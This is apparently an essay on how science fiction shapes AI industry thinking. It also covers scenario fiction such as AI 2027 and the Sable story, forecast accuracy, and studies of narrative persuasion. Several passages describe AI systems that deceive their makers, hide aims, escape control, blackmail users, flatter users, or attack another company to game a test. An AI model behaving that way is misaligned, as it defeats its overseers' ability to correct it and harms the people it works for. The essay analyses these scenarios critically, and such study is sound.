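In January 2026, Musk told American defence officials at SpaceX's base in Texas, "We want to make Star Trek real, OK?" Ali Rıza Taşkale's Aeon essay *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) opens with this scene and calls it a remarkable sales pitch. In the television series, Starfleet explores the galaxy for a peaceful federation of planets. Musk was speaking as a contractor whose launches the military buys. The comparison gives the military programme a friendly purpose, but it assumes the show's political premise, that humanity has already stopped fighting itself.

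Pethokoukis wishes that Americans pictured AI less as Skynet and more as Data, the amiable android of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Viewers know that Data is sincere because the scripts make him so. In *Justice for Dr. Pulaski*, ADH (2026) reconsiders a doctor in the series who doubts that Data is a person. ADH once resented her rudeness but now thinks she had a point, since real AI products use language in a way that falsely suggests consciousness. The doctor was probably wrong about Data, but she was right to want evidence. Like her, someone talking to a chatbot doesn't have the viewer's assurance that the machine is sincere.

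In May 2024, when OpenAI introduced a model that people could talk to aloud, Sam Altman posted the single word "her". This is the title of Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI voiced by Scarlett Johansson. Johansson then said that she had refused to let OpenAI use her voice and that one of the model's voices sounded eerily like hers. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice.

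The film illustrates easy, natural conversation well, but it is a poor argument for building such a companion. Samantha is talking to thousands of other people and is in love with hundreds of them, and eventually she and the other AIs leave humanity behind. Their maker has completely lost control of them, and nobody gets hurt only because the AIs are gentle. The company also plays almost no part in the story, whereas a real one could alter Samantha's personality or charge more for speaking to her.

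### *Foundation* and the cost of fear

Pethokoukis would replace *Dune* with Asimov's *Foundation* novels of the early 1950s. Their hero, Hari Seldon, invents psychohistory, a science that predicts the behaviour of very large populations. He foresees the fall of a galactic empire followed by thirty thousand years of barbarism, and sets up a colony, the Foundation, to shorten the barbarism to one thousand years. The colony faces a series of crises that each look fatal, but deeper forces are already moving events towards recovery. The greater danger is that frightened people will act rashly.

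Pethokoukis thinks America is in such a crisis now. He argues that two decades of slow growth have made people think others can gain only at their expense, and that advanced AI could speed up the economy if fear does not stop it. He accuses people who warn about AI of basing their warnings on *Dune*.

The advice to stay calm makes sense in the novels because Seldon has calculated that things will turn out well. Nobody has done this for AI. Suppose that precautions cost 5 units and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. The precautions are worth taking if they lower the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point, because 0.005 × 1,000 = 5. If lost growth raises their cost to 50, they must lower the probability by more than five percentage points. Pethokoukis reasonably argues that lost growth should be counted, but we can't take the probability of an AI catastrophe from *Foundation*,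 where readers learn from Seldon's calculations that the risk is close to zero.

Seldon's plan fails in *Foundation and Empire* (1952), when a mutant called the Mule, who can control people's emotions, conquers the Foundation. Seldon could not foresee one extraordinary individual because his equations described crowds. A secret group with mental powers later has to repair the plan. Someone who wants strict rules for AI could cite the same novels to argue that a superintelligence, which has no historical precedent, is more like the Mule than like an ordinary crisis.

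Gal Beckerman draws another lesson in an essay for *The Atlantic*, which the Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026) published in translation. Beckerman argues that Seldon's purpose was to build institutions that would outlast him, and that they succeed because later generations follow his plan and sometimes correct it. Musk, who read the books at ten, tends to describe them as a story of individual genius. The books support patience, institution-building and strict precaution about equally well, so they cannot settle which of the three AI requires.

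### Warnings and instruction manuals

The historian Jill Lepore makes the most sweeping charge of misreading in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). In her "Artificial State", machines owned by corporations govern citizens who never consented. It is partly a fantasy and partly something people are now building. She argues that novels warned about this future and that Silicon Valley reads them as "technical writing, a set of assembly instructions" (quoted in Kavenna's review of the book for *Literary Review*).

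Beckerman compares Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a supercomputer chooses the American president and voting as we know it has ended, with a suggestion Altman made to the podcaster Joe Rogan. Altman suggested that an AI president could talk to everyone on Earth, learn exactly what they want and optimise for their collective preferences. The two are strikingly similar, but the story doesn't show that Altman's idea would fail. A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on fiction, is that people's preferences conflict, so whoever decides how the AI weighs them would hold the real power.

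In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore says that technologists prefer "libertarian people from the 1950s", naming Robert Heinlein and Asimov, and skip Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin and Chiang. The label is unfair to Asimov, who was a liberal Democrat, and the account leaves out Banks, a socialist whose novels Musk likes. Musk's example suggests that the choice of books is not the main problem, since he can evidently read an author whose politics he rejects and take only the robots and the abundance from his work.

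The best-known version of this criticism is a joke that the writer Alex Blechman posted in 2021. In the joke, a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a technology company then proudly announces that it has built it, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. People now use the name for any product that seems to come from a dystopia.

The joke depends on the author's warning being sound and on the company having built the thing the author warned about. Both are clear from the imaginary title, but they are seldom so clear with real novels. Mark Zuckerberg spent billions of dollars on a virtual world named after the Metaverse in Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992). In the novel, America has broken up into territories run by businesses, and a villain spreads a virus that destroys people's minds. Zuckerberg's project did not break up the country or spread such a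 virus.

The British novelist Charles Stross quotes the joke with approval in his 2023 Scientific American essay *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, but most of the essay is about the origins of the science fiction that today's billionaires grew up with. He traces it to Hugo Gernsback, who launched the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926. In Stross's account, Gernsback's fiction combined capitalist success and frontier colonialism with the belief that technology solves social problems. The editor John W. Campbell, who promoted Asimov and Heinlein, added his own racism and sexism. Writers who wanted to please the same audience then recycled these ideas, and Stross compares these writers to language models trained on the output of earlier models.

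This charge conflicts with Lepore's, which is that the billionaires misread classics written as warnings. If the classics were instead advertisements for rockets, conquest and heroic inventors, the billionaires understood them, and the problem is that they agreed. Each charge may be true of different books, so a critic needs to say which book is at issue. Even Gernsback is hard to classify. He also published *Technocracy Review*, about a movement that wanted engineers to run society, but Programmable Mutter's *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum* quotes an article from it that mocks the movement as pompous.

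### Chiang on corporations

In 2017, Musk illustrated the fear of AI with the example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Ted Chiang, who writes both science fiction and essays on AI, suggested, according to Salon (2017), that technologists find this plausible because they already know Silicon Valley companies that behave the same way, pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and never asking whether it is a good idea.

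This may well explain why the idea appeals to people who run companies, but it doesn't make the danger imaginary. If anything, it makes a misspecified goal easier to take seriously. A company is made up of people with consciences and has to obey the law, yet it may still destroy a wetland because its targets don't account for it. If an AI had a similarly narrow target, fewer people might be in a position to object.

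In her interview with Scientific American, Lepore endorses Chiang's argument, which she takes to mean that the only particular reason to expect real robots to act this way is that the people who run such corporations program them. The break-ins of 2026 count against this claim if it means that machines do only what their owners want, because OpenAI did not order its agents to attack Hugging Face and the attack did not serve OpenAI's business. The claim is much more plausible if it means that companies choose how to train their systems, how well to isolate them and how fast to proceed.

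In 2021 Chiang said that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) tests this claim by sorting AI's problems according to which of the two causes them. Who benefits from AI, who pays for its energy and whether it takes publishers' income are questions about incentives under capitalism. The tendency of models to answer confidently without evidence comes more from the technology, although developers also choose to train models that please users. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since a publicly owned laboratory might share its profits fairly and still lose control of a model.

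Chiang returned to the subject in October 2026, in Charlie Jane Anders's *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. He said it was easy to see how AI helps capital against labour but very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. Anders, also a novelist, worried that stories about conscious machines now add to the industry's publicity. Chiang replied that no author could write anything straightforward enough for Musk to understand it as intended. He suggested setting such stories in the distant future or an invented world, or writing about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.

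### Finn on danger as a credential

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, is more interested in what the industry gains from telling frightening and hopeful stories together. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) says the industry's advocates describe AI as incredibly dangerous and insist that they must build it as quickly as possible. They also call it ungovernable and conclude that only the industry can regulate it. Finn suspects a financial motive ("The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer"). Both the dread and the wonder make AI seem too extraordinary for ordinary politics.

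A company can consistently say that AI is dangerous and that the company should build it anyway. This is Boromir's argument, and it is sound if a worse rival would otherwise get there first. The weak step is going from "dangerous" to "only we can regulate it", because danger is normally a reason for outside regulation, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Not everyone in the industry takes this step. Altman says that democratic institutions should stay in charge, and Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI researcher, endorsed a bill that could stop his employer's work. Finn's criticism applies best to a company that warns of extinction in public but opposes every binding rule in private, which could show up in its lobbying record.

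Finn adds that AI models are themselves trained on stories about AI, which gives the industry's choice of stories a more direct effect.

### Judging a belief by its origin

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was no evidence for the structure, but later tests supported it. In the same way, Musk's prediction about money could be right even if he took it from a novel he misunderstood. The price of robots, the supply of energy and the production delays of Tesla's humanoid robots are better evidence for judging it than *The Player of Games*.

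The origin of a belief matters when a speaker relies on authority. Suppose someone puts the chance of the abundance Musk predicts at 20%, then hears that Musk, who builds robots, believes in it. If he would be twice as likely to believe in it if it were coming as if it were not, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of about 33%. Then the listener learns that Musk took the idea from Banks and would have believed it either way. His belief is no longer evidence, since the likelihood ratio is now 1. The probability returns to 20% rather than falling to zero, because tracing a belief to a novel does not refute it.

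The same rule applies to people who worry about AI. Showing that somebody's fear began with *The Terminator* means that person's opinion carries no weight, but it doesn't weaken Good's or Wiener's arguments. The rule also applies to the critics, several of whom oppose Silicon Valley's politics but may still be right about how technologists there read fiction.

Evidence about motives can still help readers decide whose forecasts to check most carefully. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies are developing the AI and robots he expects to do most jobs. Favourite books are much weaker evidence. Boucher and McAvan infer from the name of Musk's family office, Excession, that he sees himself as a superior intellect beyond current morality, but *Excession*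 is also just the title of a Banks novel he recommends. Bill Gates loved Heinlein as a teenager, and according to Beckerman he now says that AI scares him and that we are not ready for it.

The critics are most persuasive about what the chosen stories leave out. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and a devoted *Star Trek* fan, proposed in his 1982 school graduation speech that everyone should eventually leave Earth, which would become a national park. He imagined colonies in orbit for two or three million people, and Beckerman asks where the remaining billions would go. The plan has this gap whether or not Bezos understood *Star Trek*. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), a discussion of what human flourishing might look like, Erkers was surprised by how much the two novelists she was interviewing talked about work. Musk passes over work quickly in his comparison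 with gardening, although many people get companionship and respect from their jobs as well as wages.

Critics also draw on favourite authors. Wang and Farrell (2026), in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick?*, expect a future closer to Dick's novels, with deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious. They have to defend that forecast on the same terms as Musk, but Musk has more power to act on his favourite story. He can describe it to the Pentagon's leaders and then build rockets for them, while most of the people who would live in that future can only hear about it afterwards. Lepore finds some hope in the American communities that have fought the construction of data centres and removed officials who approved them. Those voters could object without first settling how to read Asimov.

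## Stories written to forecast AI

Some people who worry about AI write *scenario fiction*, stories meant to argue for a forecast. Banks and Asimov, by contrast, wrote mainly to entertain, and other people later used their books in arguments about AI. Writers of scenario fiction can avoid Bostrom's good-story bias if they choose events because they are likely rather than dramatic, but they still have to fill in details that nobody knows.

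### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about a flock of sparrows. Tired from building nests, they imagine how easy life would be with an owl's help and decide to look for an owl egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. An elder replies that taming sounds very difficult and can wait until they have one. Most of the flock flies off to search, while two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming and find it hard, especially with no owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the fable unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

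Bostrom uses the fable to argue that if taming an owl takes longer than finding an egg, the sparrows should start on the taming first. This follows only if the owl will become dangerous before the sparrows can handle it. Bostrom barely has to defend that premise, because readers already know that owls eat small birds. If the flock had wanted a pigeon, the elder's plan to find the egg first would have been sensible. The sparrows also have no owl to practise on, whereas AI developers now have many less capable systems to practise on. Developers disagree about whether the methods that work on these systems will work on more capable ones.

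### A scenario with dates

The best-known work of scenario fiction, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is far longer and full of numbers. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as it builds AI that can take over the company's own research. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it engaging. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its work on algorithms 50% faster. Chinese spies steal a newer model in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person, and over the rest of the year its systems surpass people at everything. The story splits into two endings in the autumn. In the "race" ending, the company continues with a system it has reason to distrust, and AI exterminates humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it returns to safer systems and people survive.

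*AI 2027* states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the story is not a recommendation. The team behind it complained that claims about the future are often too vague, and wanted to write something definite enough for others to check years later. They prepared with about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but still did not expect events to follow the story closely. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but each thought it more likely than not to come later. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that things move at least that quickly.

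The date for the superhuman programmer comes largely from extrapolation. METR found that the length of programming tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. At the four-month rate, a system that could manage one-hour tasks would manage 64-hour tasks, about eight working days, after two years. The scenario has AI completing tasks that would take a person years by March 2027, which would require the doubling time to keep shrinking.

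From then on, most of the acceleration comes from AI improving AI. A *progress multiplier* of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The authors attribute about half of all AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a multiplier of 1.5 raises the total pace by only a quarter:

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25

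In the scenario, AI systems multiply the speed of AI research by 3 in January 2027 and by 4 in March, and the resulting better systems raise the multiplier further. *AI 2027* acknowledges that the year's events could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### Sable

One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a story about an AI called Sable. Its maker, a fictional company called Galvanic, gives it an enormous number of chips for one night to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable reasons mostly in a form that people cannot read. It works out that it could get more of what it wants if its makers couldn't change it, and it hides this from them. Copies of Sable later escape, steal money, recruit human helpers and release an engineered disease. People need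 AI to find cures, so they give Sable even more computing power, and eventually it becomes superintelligent and everyone dies.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story to show one way events could go, and they do not expect the real events to follow it. They think the ending is easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison makes their position clear but gives it little support. A beginner can be sure of losing because such programs have beaten people in many games, but nobody has yet played against a superintelligence.

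### How the dates have held up

Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has graded its scenario twice. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Todd's outside check, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), gives the revenue figures for September 2026.

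| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| Leading company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
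| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index, probably more in practice |
| China begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| Leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Anthropic and OpenAI were not |

The scenario places the advance from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, a year that began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), at the end of 2027, and finish in mid-2029.

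The authors chose the measures and did the grading, and other ways of averaging would have changed February's 65% to 75% or 84%. In August they removed some earlier predictions, including the programming test in the first row, one of the worst misses, so the two grades are not quite comparable. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They suspect they chose the wrong survey to measure it, which may be true, but almost any missed forecast could be explained that way.

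Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Most other forecasters did worse, usually because they were too cautious. According to Todd, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

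### The authors' revisions

The authors have revised their forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 they pushed the median date for a superhuman programmer back by a year and a half. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August they had a new method, based on how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2 times and guessed that full automation would correspond to about 20 times. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. But surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts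 employees' estimates of their own productivity.

A much larger revision came in November. A team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their own model, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance of happening by that date. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

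The METR result is weak evidence for such a large change. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If 1.4 is right, much of the five-month lead probably disappears. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily determine which estimate is right. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepted METR's findings at first but has grown less comfortable with them. He argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at research might still take much longer to master other work if it first needs data that companies can collect only slowly.

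### Why detail persuades

Even a scenario with a good record can mislead people about how likely its events are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper on what they called the *conjunction fallacy*. Two events can never be more likely together than either one is by itself, because whenever both happen, each one happens. But people often judge the combination to be more likely when the two events make a good story.

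In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, although an extra condition cannot raise the true probability.

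Each analyst saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted himself. In another experiment, though, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to students, and 85% judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

The Istanbul result does not show which group was further from the truth. The story may have led the analysts who read about Poland to guess too high, or the others may have guessed too low because they had not thought of anything that could cause such a break. In the second case, the scenario helped people notice connections they had missed, as Kokotajlo and colleagues hope theirs will. A reader can get this benefit and avoid the error by using the story to reconsider how likely the final event is, then giving the whole chain a lower probability than that event.

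### One required path or one of many

The probability of a chain falls quickly as it gets longer. Suppose a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The whole story then has a probability of

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

so a reader who finds every page convincing should still bet against the ending if there is no other way to reach it. At 80% a step, the figure is about 11%.

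Now suppose there are five independent routes to the same ending, each with only a 10% chance. The probability that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

Each of the five stories would probably be false, and the ending would still be fairly likely.

*AI 2027* and the Sable story are each presented by their authors as one example of many ways AI could lead to disaster, but critics who multiply the probabilities of a story's steps treat it as the only way. On the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable "even if a particular one is unlikely". Yudkowsky has also warned against breaking a prediction into many stages and giving each a modest probability, because people forget how much more likely the later stages become once the earlier ones have happened.

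But the five routes add up to 41% only if they are independent, and routes to an AI catastrophe are not. Nearly all of them require an AI that wants something its makers do not want and that they fail to correct in time. Suppose that premise has a 50% chance of being true, and that each of the five routes has a 20% chance if it is true and none if it is false. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs falls to

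0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5) ≈ 0.34

If the shared premise has only a 10% chance of being true, adding more routes cannot raise the total probability above 10%. Inventing further ways for Sable to escape therefore does little to persuade someone who doubts that Galvanic would build an AI with such aims.

Removing steps from a story one at a time shows which ones its ending requires. In AI 2027, OpenBrain could race against China even if nobody had stolen its model, so the theft matters little. The way the AIs think matters much more. From March 2027, OpenBrain's models reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 concedes that if the first AIs to automate research still reason honestly in English, bad aims will be much easier to notice and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Sable's unreadable thoughts matter for the same reason in If Anyone Builds It,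 Everyone Dies. In July 2026, investigators could study the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face because the agents had expressed them in words.

### Parables in place of evidence

Matthew Barnett, who had argued earlier that GPT-4 weakened the case for alarm about specifying human values, attacked the Sable book soon after it came out. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written for the website of their company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables in place of evidence. Nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter on why AI would acquire alien motives contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about another invented AI, but effectively no research on real systems.

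Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier, weaker systems, not for a real hostile superintelligence as proof. They say Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat friendly behaviour as poor evidence because companies train chatbots to be friendly. One could dismiss any kindness this way. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

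The book's online appendix does list real incidents, such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update, and presents them as what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. This makes the theory easier to test than Barnett and colleagues allow, but it also means that an absence of such incidents counts against the theory. Suppose the theory gives a 60% chance of seeing incidents in a model and the rival theory gives 30%. Seeing them doubles the odds in favour of alien drives, and seeing none multiplies those odds by 40 ÷ 70, or about 0.57. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably call good behaviour weak evidence against their theory, but they can't dismiss it entirely.

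Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are human failings, not alien ones. That is a fair criticism of the theory, though not very reassuring. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, just by having selfish preferences. Another commenter defended arguments that rest on logic, since some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable. That can be true, but anyone who relies on it has to explain in advance why weaker systems would look safe, and then accept that their safe behaviour supports both sides equally.

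The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that methods tested on weak AI must work the first time on AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are about as hard to switch off as Microsoft but no more able to conquer the world. They think developers can find and fix faults during this period. The break-ins of 2026 look like part of it, though OpenAI's first fix to its tests held for only about a day.

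### What each story allows people to check

People usually defend concrete scenarios by saying that they expose their authors' assumptions and let others test them. This defence holds for the figures in *AI 2027* on revenue, chips and programming, which could be checked and have been wrong several times. *AI 2027* warned that its forecast up to the end of 2026 was much better grounded than the rest, so only the better-grounded part has been tested so far.

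The later dates may become impossible to check, because they assume that nobody slows down on purpose, and the forecasters now want people to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and then an international agreement, and refers readers to a newer scenario, *AI 2040*, for one version of it. He also uses the group's model to estimate that Anthropic's recent six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, so readers can judge that estimate only by judging the model.

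The Sable story gives no dates, and no one survives its ending, but researchers can check its early steps by looking for models that hide their aims, copy themselves to outside servers or try to stop their makers from changing them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in secret and broke into another company, as Sable does, but they were trying to get a better score on a test and did not try to protect their aims from further training. The attack makes Sable's methods easier to believe than they were in 2025, but belief in its motive still depends on argument.

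*AI 2027* has the same gap. Its two endings share everything that happens before the autumn of 2027, so a correct prediction about revenue or programming before then is not evidence for either one. The endings differ in whether the AIs' goals are really the ones their makers intended. In the April 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's latest model fabricates less data as its honesty training goes on, and the safety team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

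## What stories do to public opinion and policy

People write scenario fiction to change readers' minds about AI. Psychologists have shown that stories can shift beliefs, but much of their evidence comes from stories about other subjects, and the shifts are often small. The evidence that fiction has changed what governments do is weaker, and the best-known examples are anecdotes about presidents watching films.

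### Readers absorbed in a story

Yudkowsky supposed that a film can distort the judgement even of viewers who know it is fiction. Green and Brock (2000) tested a similar idea with short stories in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*. They defined *transportation* as being so absorbed in a story that attention, feelings and mental images all centre on it. They argued that an absorbed reader is less inclined to dispute what the story implies, experiences its events a little as if they were real, and grows attached to its characters. They measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether the reader could easily picture the events.

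In one experiment, 97 undergraduates read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some saw the story laid out as a newspaper report, others as a piece from a fiction magazine. The label made no difference to how absorbed they were and almost none to their beliefs. The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common. They also seemed keener to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, though that difference could have been chance. In a second experiment, highly absorbed readers found fewer passages that seemed false.

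People who already thought malls were dangerous might have found the story more gripping, which would weaken these comparisons. Green and Brock therefore asked 50 students about their beliefs some weeks before they read the story, and those beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became. In their last experiment, with 258 students, they varied absorption themselves by having some students read a story as they would for pleasure and others look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. The story was about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg but refuse to harm each other. Green and Brock then measured agreement with its implied beliefs about loyalty and friendship on a scale from 1 to 7.

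| Group | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Read no story, or an unrelated one | 4.50 |
| Read the story while looking for hard words | 4.65 |
| Read the story as if for pleasure | 4.86 |

The story shifted ordinary readers' views by 0.36 of a point, and the distracting task reduced that shift by more than half. Again, whether the students thought the events had really happened made no difference.

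This supports Yudkowsky's claim that knowing a story is fiction gives little protection against its influence. But the readers were all students, and they answered immediately after reading. The mall story was also true, adapted from a book on how people die, so even students who took it for fiction read about something that could happen at their local mall. A story about a robot from the future might not have affected them the same way.

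Fiction does not always persuade people. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found that conspiracist fiction did not make its audience more inclined to believe in conspiracies. *Narrative Transportation*, a review by Green and Appel (2024), suggests that a story might fail to persuade people if it contradicts their own experience, because they may start to read it critically and become less absorbed. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to draft letters might therefore resist a film about murderous computers. The review also revises the original theory, which held that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. In one study, the more absorbed people were, the more they thought about themselves and the real world.

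Some stories may affect what people think is justified more than what they think is true. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The fiction did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. This result may be relevant to the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home, who had called himself a "Butlerian Jihadist", but the experiments measured only what people said, and saying that violence can be justified is very different from committing it.

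### Calling a weapon a killer robot

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018) and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, sometimes using the phrase "killer robots", and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got the question about films and series first, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their views on the weapons.

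Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Asking the question about films first increased this opposition, but only among the biggest fans.

The link between watching and opposition doesn't show that films changed anyone's mind, since people who already distrust military technology may enjoy films that reflect that distrust. The results from the reminder are better evidence, because Young and Carpenter controlled who got it. But few people count as the keenest fans. If they made up a tenth of the sample, about 50 would have received the reminder and 50 would not, and chance could easily produce a difference of ten percentage points between groups of that size.

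The lack of an overall effect also does not show that science fiction films have had no influence on opinion. By 2018 *The Terminator* was more than thirty years old, and most Americans had probably seen or heard of it. Reminding people of such films tests whether they think differently when the films are on their minds, but not what they would think if nobody had ever made one. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and Young and Carpenter conclude that people fear the weapons themselves. That is probably right, though people do not always know where their fears came from.

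An earlier survey by Carpenter likewise found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". The phrase seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign, so it may have influenced editors more than the public. *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, a separate study by Carpenter, draws on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of their events. These methods can show how advocates use science fiction and what they hope to gain from it, but not whether it influences anyone else.

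### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Critics of stories about superintelligence often say that these stories distract people from the harm AI is doing now, and some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* agreed. One remarked that Bostrom's book and a similar one by the physicist Max Tegmark contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk.

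Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. They saw five news headlines with short summaries about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

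Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about extinction whichever headlines people saw.

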